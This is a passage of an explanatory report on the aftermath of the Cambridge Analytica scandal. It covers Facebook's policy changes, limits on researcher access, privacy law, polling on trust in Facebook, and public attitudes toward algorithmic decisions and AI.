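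Facebook also closed Partner Categories, a service that let advertisers choose audiences using data from brokers such as Acxiom. SCL/CA had not needed that service, because AggregateIQ uploaded lists of voters to Facebook directly. Campaigns can still upload lists they have bought. Since July 2018 Facebook has asked advertisers where their lists came from, but it largely has to trust their answers.

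In May 2018 Facebook opened a public archive of American political advertisements, now part of its Ad Library. It keeps each advertisement for seven years and shows who paid, roughly how much they spent, and the age, sex and location of the people who saw it. The archive does much of what the Honest Ads Act would have required, but Facebook can change it at any time.

If the archive had existed in 2016, it would have preserved the Trump campaign's advertisements, including the "super predators" video. But it probably would not have shown whether the video went to the voters marked "Deterrence", because the archive has no breakdown by race and Facebook doesn't publish the lists that advertisers upload.

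In January 2022 Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, removed thousands of options for targeting people by their interest in sensitive subjects. Advertisers could no longer select people interested in "Jewish holidays", "LGBT culture" or political causes. This made it harder to target people by their likely politics or religion, though campaigns could still upload lists of registered Republicans or Democrats. The change had little effect on targeting by personality. In the cosmetics experiment, for example, Matz and colleagues found introverts by selecting fans of "Stargate", which is not a sensitive subject.

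### What researchers lost

Academics had used the same interfaces as app developers, mostly to download public posts and comments, and many lost access in 2018. Axel Bruns, a media scholar in Australia, called this the "APIcalypse" in a 2019 article. He argued that the platforms were using the scandal as an excuse to avoid critical research.

Facebook had a serious argument for restricting researchers, because Kogan was one and even honest researchers could be careless with data. In May 2018 New Scientist reported that a working password for the myPersonality data had been online for about four years. David Stillwell had refused to sell that data to SCL/CA, but anyone who found the password could have downloaded it. Facebook banned the myPersonality app in August, saying that its operators had refused an audit and had shared people's information with only limited protections.

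These cases justify checks on who receives private data, but they are a weaker reason to restrict access to public posts, which anyone can read one at a time. Facebook offered some alternatives. Through Social Science One, a partnership with academics, it released data in 2020 on tens of millions of links that people had shared, with random noise added to protect individuals. In 2021 it admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users. The mistake had gone unnoticed while researchers were using the data because outsiders could not inspect the original records.

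Meta also owned CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to see which public posts were spreading. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement is open to approved academic and nonprofit researchers, but not to most news organisations.

Facebook's argument was weakest against the Ad Observatory at New York University. Its volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. These records could help show how campaigns had targeted people, which the public archive mostly left out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing the privacy programme required by its settlement with the FTC. An FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research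 in the public interest.

Facebook also complained that the extension collected information about people who had not installed it. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, not the volunteers' friends. If they are right, the comparison with Kogan fails, because the volunteers knew what they were sharing and the extension did not collect anyone else's private likes.

### Would these changes have stopped SCL/CA?

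Ending the friend permission would have stopped nearly all of the 2014 collection if Facebook had applied the change to existing apps immediately. The 2018 approval requirement might have stopped the rest, because Kogan would have needed Facebook's approval even to collect the installers' likes. Facebook had refused his request for more data in May 2014, so a reviewer would probably have refused this request too, unless persuaded by the claim that the data was for research.

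The California act would have done much less. It would have applied to GSR once the company was scoring people in all 50 states, because the original threshold was data on 50,000 Californians. If Californians made up 12% of the 30 million, as they do of the American population, GSR held data on about 3.6 million of them. But GSR could have sold an adult's scores until that person told it to stop, and hardly any of the installers' friends had heard of the company. The act does forbid a company that has bought people's data to resell it without giving them explicit notice and a chance to refuse, but lawyers could have disputed whether Facebook had sold Kogan anything.

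The federal bill that failed in 2022 would have restricted GSR's data collection more than the SECURE Data Act would. It would generally have limited companies to data they needed for a service somebody had requested, and a personality quiz doesn't need to know what a participant's friends had liked on Facebook. The SECURE Data Act would limit companies to data they needed for purposes they had disclosed, so GSR could have tried to comply by disclosing that it intended to sell the scores.

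A campaign buying data from brokers would face few of these obstacles. About 96% of the data points in the ICO's inventory of SCL/CA's data came from voter files and commercial data suppliers, not from Kogan. State privacy laws generally exempt public records, which usually include voter registrations. California's law also exempts most nonprofits, and so probably most campaigns. It applies to large data brokers, but they can sell an adult's data until that person objects.

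California has made objecting easier by requiring data brokers, since August 2026, to act on deletion requests that residents send to all of them at once through a state website. This is probably the most useful American protection against another company like SCL/Cambridge Analytica, but only for Californians who know about it. If 5% of Californians used the website, brokers could still sell data about the other 95%, whereas a law requiring permission first would let them sell data only about people who had agreed.

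An American campaign could therefore still buy a list of voters, predict their personalities, upload the list to Facebook and show each personality type a different advertisement. It would have to disclose who paid for them, but in most states it would not have to tell voters about the predictions.

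## Did people trust and use Facebook less afterwards?

In surveys after the scandal, most Americans said they did not trust Facebook with their data, and many said they had cut back on using it. Very few closed their accounts. The number of people using Facebook every day kept rising, and so did the company's revenue. People spent less time on Facebook and posted less, but the decline in use had begun by 2016, so it is hard to say how much the scandal contributed.

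### What people told pollsters

The most dramatic drop in trust appeared in a survey by the Ponemon Institute, an American privacy research group. In April 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress, the institute asked 3,000 American users if they agreed that "Facebook is committed to protecting the privacy of personal information". AdNews reported that 27% agreed, down from 79% in 2017.

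A drop of 52 points in a year is so large that it raises some doubt about the initial 79%. The institute's chairman, Larry Ponemon, thought Facebook had scored well because people spent so much time on it, according to Fox News. If so, the 79% partly measured how much people enjoyed Facebook. The institute also repeated the question while the hearings were in the news. Trust very probably fell, but the 52-point drop is a poor measure of how much of the fall lasted.

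In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that March, 41% of Americans trusted Facebook to obey the laws protecting their personal information, compared with 66% for Amazon, 62% for Google and 60% for Microsoft. PYMNTS, which reported the results, wrote that most Americans "no longer" trusted Facebook, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. The gap between Facebook and the other companies is more informative, because general distrust of technology companies would not explain it.

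The best-known survey of what people did is Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018). Between 29 May and 11 June, Pew asked American adults who used Facebook what they had done in the past 12 months:

- 54% had adjusted their privacy settings
- 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more
- 26% had deleted the app from their phone
- 74% had done at least one of these.

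The poll had 4,594 respondents, according to CBS News' *Unfriending Facebook*. The question covered 52 weeks, no more than 12 of them after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, though many reports treated the results as a reaction to it. Someone who took a break in August 2017 to study for an exam would count towards the 42% who reported a break. Deleting the app also leaves the account open, so the person can still log in through a web browser. Among users under 30, 44% had deleted the app, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over. Young people were already moving to other services such as Instagram, which may explain the difference as much as privacy concerns do.

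Changing privacy settings mostly limits what other people can see, and does little to limit what Facebook itself collects. Only 9% of users had downloaded the data Facebook held about them.

Another Reuters/Ipsos poll, at the end of April 2018, asked just over 2,000 social media users whether they had changed how often they used Facebook. MarTech's *Survey* reports that 74% still used it every day. According to *Many Facebook Users Are Sharing Less Content* (Kats, 2018), nearly half of American users said their use had not changed, and over a quarter said they were using Facebook more. Another 18% said they used it less, and 1% said they had deleted their account.

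### What Facebook's own figures show

Facebook's quarterly results tell a similar story about departures:

| Quarter | Daily users worldwide | Daily users in US and Canada | Daily users in Europe | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 1.40 billion | 184 million | 277 million | $13.0 billion |
| January–March 2018 | 1.45 billion | 185 million | 282 million | $12.0 billion |
| April–June 2018 | 1.47 billion | 185 million | 279 million | $13.2 billion |
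| July–September 2018 | 1.49 billion | 185 million | 278 million | $13.7 billion |
| October–December 2018 | 1.52 billion | 186 million | 282 million | $16.9 billion |

In the United States and Canada, where most of the affected people lived, the number of daily users barely changed. In Europe, Facebook lost four million daily users over the summer and regained them by the end of the year. It blamed the dip on the GDPR, which had required it to ask Europeans to review their privacy choices. In Australia, monthly users stayed at 15 million throughout the year after the scandal, according to The Conversation.

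Facebook's shares fell 19% on 26 July 2018, the day after it published its second-quarter results. This was a far bigger fall than in the first week of the scandal. The company had warned that revenue growth would slow, partly because it was giving people more choices about their data. Revenue in the last quarter of 2018 was still 30% higher than a year earlier. Revenue reflects what advertisers will pay, and they had little reason to leave while people kept using Facebook.

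Facebook counts someone as a daily user whether they log in for two minutes or two hours, so people could lose much of their interest in Facebook without affecting the user figures.

### Did people use it less?

They did, but the timing makes the cause unclear. Fortune (2018) reported that Nielsen, an audience measurement company, found that the average user spent about 8% less time on Facebook's main site in early 2018, even though the site had 4% more users. The decline went back to 2016, according to Business Insider's *Facebook is losing its grip on users' attention*.

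The decline in time spent on Facebook's apps seems to have sped up after the scandal. Rappler (2018) gives the share of people's digital time that went to Facebook and its other apps each August as 18.5% in 2016, 16.9% in 2017 and 14.3% in 2018, a fall of about 9% in the first year and 15% in the second. By September 2018, the time each user spent on the core Facebook service was down 20% in a year, while use of Instagram was up 41%, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Properties Surrender Market Share*. Facebook owns Instagram, so anyone who switched in protest was still giving their data to the same company.

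However, some of the later decline was deliberate, because Facebook had changed its news feed to show fewer viral videos. In January 2018, about six weeks before the scandal, Zuckerberg told investors that this had already cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

Hern (2019), in *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests*, reported figures from the analytics firm Mixpanel showing that likes, shares and posts on Facebook had dropped by almost 20% since April 2018. They fell by more than 10% in the first month, partly recovered over the summer, then fell again. Facebook replied that use was growing by other measures. The figures start in April, so they can't show whether activity was already falling at the same rate before the story broke.

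A better test would compare people exposed to the scandal with people who were not. Kim (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Digital Engagement*, attempted this with an annual survey in South Korea, where the scandal was also big news. The study compares 1,966 people who used Facebook in June 2017 with 5,870 who did not. After the scandal, the Facebook users became 9.9 percentage points less likely than the others to take part in online communities such as discussion forums. They also posted there less often and became less likely to use social networks.

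Oddly, the Facebook users' stated concern about privacy fell between 2017 and 2018, as part of a general trend. Kim suggests that the scandal made people more sensitive to the worries they already had.

A simpler possibility is that the gap between the groups would have narrowed anyway, because people who are unusually active online in one year tend to be less active later, and inactive people can only become more active. The Facebook users also became 6.4 points less likely to use email relative to the others, which the scandal does not obviously explain. Kim had only one survey from before the scandal, so could not check whether the two groups had been following the same path, and warns against reading the results as proof of cause and effect.

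### The people who learned that their data was taken

On 9 April 2018, Facebook began telling users whether the quiz app had taken their data. In *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026) used this as a natural experiment. They surveyed American Facebook users on 7 and 8 April, before the notices went out, and again from 24 to 27 April. Of the 380 who completed both surveys, 104 had learned that they were affected and 276 that they were not.

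Compared with the unaffected group, affected users' trust in Facebook fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and their intention to keep using it fell by 0.24. The notice seems to have prolonged feelings of violation, such as anger, rather than intensified them. These feelings rose by 0.41 relative to the unaffected group, mainly because they subsided among unaffected users during those two weeks but not among affected users.

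The fall in people's intention to stay came mostly from those who had installed the app themselves. When Schlackl and colleagues looked only at the 77 people whose data had come through a friend, the fall disappeared. The other 27 affected people, who had apparently installed the app, made up 7% of the sample of 380, whereas installers were roughly 0.1% of American Facebook users. The researchers had recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Kogan had also found some of his early participants, so installers were overrepresented and the result may not apply to Facebook users in general.

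Six months later, 183 of the participants answered a third survey, and the differences between the two groups had disappeared. This doesn't show that trust had returned to its earlier level, because all three surveys took place after the story broke. If everyone's trust had fallen in March and stayed low, affected and unaffected users would still look alike. The study also relied on what people said they intended to do. Participants reported their Facebook use only in the first survey, so the study can't show whether it changed.

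### What users told interviewers

Interviews can show how people reasoned about staying on Facebook, but not how common each reason was. For *It wouldn't happen to me* (2020), Hinds, Williams and Joinson held semi-structured interviews with 30 people at a British university and grouped their answers into themes. None had deleted their account because of the scandal, and most expressed little concern. They often thought themselves immune to advertisements tailored to their personality. They also understood little about what a company could infer from their friends' data, even though the scandal had reached nearly everyone affected through their friends.

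The participants all came from one university. The study included no interviews from before the scandal, so it can't show whether their views had changed. British users were also unlikely to be among the voters whose profiles reached Cambridge Analytica, so some of the participants' calm may have been justified.

An interviewer spoke to ten students aged 18 to 29 at a university in the American Midwest in October and November 2018. All of them knew about the scandal, and seven were not surprised by it. Only one had deactivated his account in response. He felt exploited, but later came back because Facebook helped him reach strangers who could advise him about college applications. Another student said about 90% of the people she loved lived far away. The interviewer had looked for equal numbers of current and former users but found only one person who counted as a former user, and he had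 not permanently deleted his account. Ten volunteers are weak evidence of how many students elsewhere had left.

In a study of privacy in Israel, young adults interviewed after the scandal were more inclined to defend Facebook than those interviewed before it. Researchers interviewed 26 people in December 2017 and another 24 in April 2018. Most were students. Before the scandal, some objected to Facebook's data collection as an invasion of their privacy. Afterwards, people more often said that users were responsible for protecting themselves, that a free service had to make money somehow, or that companies had always behaved like this, and one said that it was capitalism and wasn't illegal.

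The interviews do not show that the scandal made surveillance seem normal, because the two rounds involved different people, and in the second the interviewers asked about Cambridge Analytica if nobody had mentioned it. People who have just heard about a scandal involving a service they use every day have a reason to defend using it that they may not have had four months earlier. Five of the 24 had not heard of the scandal at all.

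### Why did worried people stay?

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the *privacy paradox*. Fleming, Bayliss and colleagues (2021) write in *The role of personal data value, culture and self-construal* that most people in many countries say they are very or extremely concerned about privacy but are careless with their data, and that there is no agreed explanation. Part of the gap may be an illusion, because closing an account is an extreme response. Someone who stops posting photographs of their children has acted on their concern, but Facebook still counts them as a user.

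One proposed explanation for why people stayed on Facebook is resignation. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), the American communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow argued that people want to control their data but believe they can't, and that companies encourage this belief with confusing policies and settings. On this view, staying doesn't imply approval. The feeling was common before the scandal. In *Nothing to hide nothing to lose* (2018), Marwick and Hargittai found that many participants distrusted both companies and governments but saw little chance of protecting themselves. In *Understanding privacy perspectives following data breaches* (2021), Hinds recalls that people told the research team after the scandal that the "damage is done".

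Schlackl and colleagues found that users who had been through earlier data breaches were at least as upset as other users to learn that Kogan's app had their data. But only users who had not been through a breach became less willing to stay on Facebook. Earlier breaches seem to have led people to expect little from leaving, though they still cared about what had happened.

Another explanation is that people stayed on Facebook because they didn't want to lose touch with others. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured what Facebook was worth to its users by paying Americans to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the November 2018 elections. Half of the participants wanted about $100 or more to do it. This was only months after the scandal, so a vague worry about a quiz would have had to outweigh the considerable value people still placed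 on Facebook. However, that amount reflects everything they liked about Facebook, including the jokes and the news, and not only keeping in touch.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues came closer to isolating how other people's use of a platform affects a person's decision to stay. American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave together. Many of them used a service they would have preferred not to exist. Facebook may have kept some users in the same way, though the study did not test this.

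People may also stay because they think that only others are at risk. Cho et al. (2023) explain that social media users tend to believe this about privacy, so they worry about society without protecting themselves. Hinds and colleagues' interviewees said much the same about political advertising. They were probably mostly right about themselves, since a single advertisement persuades few people, but they would be wrong to think that everyone else is easily persuaded.

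This last explanation can't account for much by itself. The notices in April 2018 told people that their own data had been taken, so they could no longer think the scandal had affected only other people, though they may still have believed that no advertisement could sway them. Yet those affected through a friend were no less willing to stay on Facebook.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If people stay because they don't care about their data, they should share it even when refusing is easy. If they care but feel resigned, they should refuse once they have a privacy control that works. If they stay because of their contacts, they should leave when their friends can leave with them. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some users an effective privacy control and helping others move to a new service with their friends. Nobody appears to have done this with Facebook's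 users after the scandal.

The nearest thing to a test of whether Facebook users cared about privacy came in April 2021, when Apple began to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people who saw the request appear to have refused, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. People could refuse with one tap and without losing touch with friends. The wording of Apple's request may have encouraged them to say no, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they never cared. It doesn't show whether resignation or the difficulty of leaving had done more to keep people on Facebook, because Apple's control removed both obstacles.

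### Trust since 2018

Pew Research Center found that about the same share of American adults used Facebook in early 2019 as a year earlier. Worldwide, Facebook had 2.11 billion daily users in December 2023, the last month for which Meta published a separate figure for Facebook.

Trust is harder to track because pollsters asked different questions. In a November 2021 poll by the Washington Post and the Schar School, 72% of American internet users said they trusted Facebook little or not at all with their personal data. This doesn't form a trend with the two 2018 results, although it looks worse, because Reuters/Ipsos had asked whether Facebook would obey the law and Ponemon had asked about its commitment to privacy.

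Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, came closest to repeating the same survey, questioning 2,014 adults in May 2018 and running a nearly identical survey in January 2019. It found that trust in Facebook had clearly declined. In the second survey, 63% of account holders thought Facebook should not be allowed to collect data about them when they were not using it.

Both surveys took place after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, so they missed any immediate fall in trust. The later decline had many other possible causes. In September 2018 Facebook revealed that hackers had broken into tens of millions of accounts, and in December the New York Times reported that it had given large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon special access to users' data. By 2021 there had also been arguments over false claims about vaccines and elections, and Frances Haugen, a former employee,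 had leaked internal research on the harm Instagram might do to teenagers.

Respondents could hardly have said how much of their distrust came from each of these. Consumer Reports' pollsters faced the same difficulty in the *Social Media Survey* (2019). Four questions in the first survey had named Cambridge Analytica. By January the pollsters considered the scandal "somewhat dated", so they added "or any other social media data scandals".

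## What does the case show about public concern over algorithmic decisions?

The case is good evidence that people object when somebody collects their data for one purpose and uses it for another. It is weak evidence of how they feel about automated decisions on loans, jobs or parole, because Cambridge Analytica chose audiences for advertisements and made no such decisions. In a survey less than three months after the scandal broke, most Americans called several kinds of automated decision unacceptable, but often for reasons that had little to do with the scandal, such as the lack of human involvement. Concern about AI has grown since late 2022, but nobody has shown that the scandal contributed to this.

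### An advertisement and a parole score

SCL/CA's personality scores and a parole board's risk scores come from the same kind of program, but an error matters far more to a prisoner than to a voter.

| | Political advertisement | Parole score | Hiring filter | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes for one person | A message that misses its mark | Months or years in prison | A chance at a job | A loan or a home |
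| Visibility | People see the advertisement but rarely the prediction | Prisoners know the decision, but perhaps not how the score works | Applicants often see only a rejection | Applicants know about the refusal |
| Accuracy needed | Slightly better than chance | High for each prisoner | High for applicants, less so for an employer with plenty of them | High for applicants, right on average for the lender |
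| Chance to appeal | None | Some, depending on the place | Usually little | Applicants can correct errors or try another lender |
| Who answers for errors | Unclear: the campaign, the consultant or the platform | The parole board | The employer | The lender and the credit agency |

Suppose a parole board had to release the safer half of 1,000 prisoners and ranked them by a score as weak as Kogan's, with a correlation of 0.3 between the score and the real risk. About 200 of the 500 it kept in prison would belong in the safer half, whereas an advertiser who made the same mistakes would only have shown 200 people the wrong holiday picture.

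Algorithms used outside advertising can also predict poorly. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It was right about 65% of the time, compared with an average of about 62% for online volunteers who read a short description of each defendant. Poor predictions are much more worrying in court than in advertising because a defendant may lose their freedom.

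The scandal does resemble some automated decisions in that voters could not see the profiling and the data came from a setting unrelated to its later use. A lender that scores applicants on their shopping or browsing raises both problems, with much more at stake.

### What Americans objected to in 2018

Pew Research Center asked Americans about a score like that between 29 May and 11 June 2018, in the same poll of 4,594 adults that covered breaks from Facebook. It published the results in November in *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018). Pew described four programs, all based on real ones. The first used data about many kinds of behaviour to help businesses decide whom to offer loans or special deals. The second used videos to compare job applicants with successful employees, and the third passed on only the résumés that scored above a threshold. The fourth compared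 prisoners up for parole with other people convicted of crimes.

| Program | Unacceptable | Fair to the people it judges | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance score | 68% | 32% | 54% |
| Video analysis of job interviews | 67% | 33% | 39% |
| Résumé screening | a majority (41% found it acceptable) | 43% | 47% |
| Parole score | 56% | 50% | 49% |

The finance score was an exception. More than half of respondents thought it would identify good customers, but fewer than a third thought it was fair. A more accurate score would not have satisfied people who thought it worked but still objected to it.

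Pew also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Of those who objected to the finance score, 26% said that it violated privacy, 20% that online data did not represent a person accurately, and 15% that it could be unfair or discriminatory. Privacy was not among the main complaints about the other three programs. Of those who objected to résumé screening, 36% said that it took the human element out of hiring, which was the most common complaint. Of those who objected to the parole score, 26% said that every person or situation was different, and 25% that the score ignored people's capacity to change or might rest on poor information. These percentages exclude people who found the program acceptable, so the 26% who said the finance score violated privacy were about 18% of all adults.

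Opinions about fairness also varied by race. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to think the finance score was fair (45% compared with 25%), but they were also more likely to think the parole score was unfair (61% compared with 49%).

The poll question closest to Cambridge Analytica's business asked social media users how a site could acceptably use their data. Of these users, 75% accepted its use to recommend events, and 37% accepted its use to deliver messages from political campaigns. A site could use the same data and even the same prediction for both, so people were evidently judging the purpose.

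### When do people accept a computer's judgement?

Most people in a poll have never knowingly used the programs they are asked about, but experiments can show what people do when a program gives them advice.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose whether their bonus payments would depend on a program's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the program make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. People seemed to lose confidence in a program faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. Avoiding algorithms often leads to worse forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

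*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports nearly the opposite. Participants made an estimate, such as how popular a song would become, then received advice and could revise their answer. They followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

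The two results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against a program after watching it make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of past performance to judge. There is also little at stake in accepting a computer's judgment about a pop song.

In a 2020 study, *In AI we trust?*, Theo Araujo and colleagues had 958 Dutch people read about decisions in the media, health care and the courts. Participants were generally worried about the risks of automated decisions, but when they rated a specific decision, they often judged AI to be as good as a human expert or better. People may therefore sound more hostile in a poll that covers only "AI" or "algorithms" in general than they would be to a particular use.

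A later review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, for example. A parole decision would often fail at least the second condition, since so many of Pew's objectors said that every prisoner is different.

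The average dislike of AI is small. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations in favour of humans. If ratings follow bell curves, someone judging a human's work would give a higher rating than someone judging an AI's about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. The review also found that attitudes were changing quickly and depended heavily on context and on how researchers measured them.

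Moral choices seem to be a special case. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that people objected to algorithms making them partly because they expected an algorithm to consider only outcomes. A parole board weighs a prisoner's freedom against the safety of strangers, so people might object to an algorithm making that decision even if it predicted reoffending better than the board.

### Which worries go with which decisions?

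Few surveys have asked the same people about political advertising and automated decisions. The best is *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations. They surveyed 4,010 adults in late 2022 and asked each of them about nine of 17 uses of AI. Respondents could pick as many concerns as they liked from a list written for each use. The top three were:

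| Use | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted political advertising | Invasion of privacy (51%) | Sharing of personal information (48%) | Less varied content (46%) |
| Assessing job applicants | Overreliance on the program (64%) | Neglect of individual circumstances (61%) | Unclear decisions (52%) |
| Assessing loan applicants | Neglect of individual circumstances (52%) | Overreliance on the program (51%) | Unclear decisions (49%) |

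Concern outweighed perceived benefit for political advertising and job applications, but not for loans. Concern therefore did not simply rise with the stakes, since a borrower has more to lose than someone looking at an advertisement. But a borrower can also see the benefit of a faster decision. Another British survey, the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found more hostility to loan scoring. Its respondents had to choose between uses of AI, and they preferred uses such as detecting cancer to loan scoring. People may tolerate loan scoring when they consider it alone and still rank it below other uses.

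*Data use* is the concern that best fits the scandal, and it now extends well beyond advertising. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the second round of the Ada and Turing survey, left out advertising but found that 33% worried about the security of their personal information when AI assesses claims for welfare benefits, up from 19% in the first round. For police facial recognition, the share worried about the gathering and sharing of personal information rose from 38% to 56%. The samples differed somewhat between rounds, so the Ada Lovelace Institute treats these changes as only indicative.

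Concern about *loss of human judgement* depends much more on the type of decision. It was the leading worry about hiring but barely arises with advertising, where few people expect a human to choose what they see.

Concern about *unfairness* depends on whom the program judges and what it replaces. In the first British survey, about 40% said that a benefit of using programs to assess job or loan applicants was that they would be less likely than humans to discriminate. In the second survey, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public.

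*Manipulation* is mostly a concern in advertising and politics, since a credit score judges people without trying to persuade them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of those surveyed, 81% were concerned about manipulation or harmful use of AI, compared with 82% for loss of privacy or intellectual property and 68% for bias. And 64% worried that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. The fear associated with Cambridge Analytica is therefore still very common, although it is now more about fake videos and automated accounts than personality scores.

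### Did the scandal cause today's distrust?

Many people distrust AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 46% of people were willing to trust it. In Britain, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In February, Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly.

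The major surveys cannot show whether the scandal contributed to public concern, because none of them included the same question about algorithms both before and after March 2018. Pew's 2018 poll has no earlier round, so it cannot show whether the share who would accept political messages based on their data was higher than 37% a few months earlier. The longer series on AI all begin too late for a before-and-after comparison.

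The later surveys at least show when concern rose. Pew found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. By August 2023 the share was 52%, and it has stayed close to that since. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%, and the share willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%. Japan had one of the biggest falls, from 43% to 21%.

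The scandal is unlikely to have caused this rise, which came almost five years later. It could still have raised concern before the surveys began, or made people quicker to suspect AI when it arrived. A very rough comparison between countries doesn't support the theory that the scandal raised concern. Most of the people whose data Kogan's app may have taken were American, yet 41% of Americans were willing to trust AI in the 47-country survey, compared with 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland. This proves little, because countries differ in so many other ways.

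Studies that name the scandal have mostly measured trust in Facebook or people's activity online, rather than concern over algorithmic decisions. In the study of users whom Facebook notified in April 2018, the difference in trust between affected and unaffected people disappeared within six months. This gives no sign that having one's own data taken had a lasting effect on trust, though it doesn't rule out a lasting effect on everybody.

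Public concern also has more obvious causes. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that about the same share of Britons worried about its economic effects. Many people also believe they have encountered AI's harms themselves. In the 2025 British survey, 61% reported coming across false information online that might have been AI-generated, and 58% reported financial fraud or scams that might have involved AI.

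Other cases are more likely origins of distrust in automated decisions than Cambridge Analytica. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed for 18-year-olds. Students protested, and the government abandoned the results within days. In the Netherlands, the tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring program, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. These programs made or shaped decisions about identifiable people, and those people knew what they had lost as a result.

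The scandal probably gave many people a memorable example of a worry they already had or would soon have had anyway. The surveys do not support a stronger claim.

### Would the remedies people want make them trust AI more?

In the 2025 British survey, 72% of people chose laws and regulation as something that would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% chose a way to appeal against its decisions, and 61% chose information on how it had reached them. A later poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by TechRound, found that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. In the 47-country survey, 86% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if people could opt out of having their data used, and 84% if a human could override it. However, these answers are people's predictions of how they would feel, which are not always accurate.

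Explanations have had less effect on people's willingness to use a model than is often expected. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes an experiment with 280 participants, some of whom could see how a model reached its predictions. Seeing this had only a small effect on their willingness to use the model, and that effect could have been due to chance, while letting people adjust the predictions had a clear effect.

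An explanation can also raise trust without justifying it. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Malin Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested a nutrition app that gave some users explanations with no real content, along the lines of "we recommend this because our algorithm chose it". Users trusted the app about as much as when the explanation was genuine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) found that people who could see the workings of a simple model for pricing flats were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

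This complicates the British public's preference for explanations. Only 8% thought accuracy more important than an explanation, while 62% wanted either an explanation every time or a human to make the decision and explain it. There are also good reasons apart from trust to want an explanation. A refused borrower, for example, needs one that is specific enough to check in order to find out that the lender had the wrong income.

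Human involvement has better support as a way to increase acceptance of algorithms. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reviews earlier research in which human involvement and control over a program's output both reduced aversion. In a follow-up to their 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly, and that how much they could change them made almost no difference. This suggests that people cared more about having some control than about correcting particular errors.

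It is much less clear that a human reviewer improves decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally could not provide the oversight expected of them. They tend to defer to the program when it is wrong and override it when it is right. The experienced forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues made the second mistake. A parole board that reviews every score might therefore reassure the public without reducing the number of people wrongly denied parole.

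There is less research on appeals. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested something fairly close to an appeal in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), a small laboratory study in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Participants thought the process fairer once they could change the result together, whereas explaining the result sometimes made it seem less fair. Appeals can also correct mistakes, whether or not they increase trust. But people have to know that there is something to appeal against. In the British survey, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses benefit claims.

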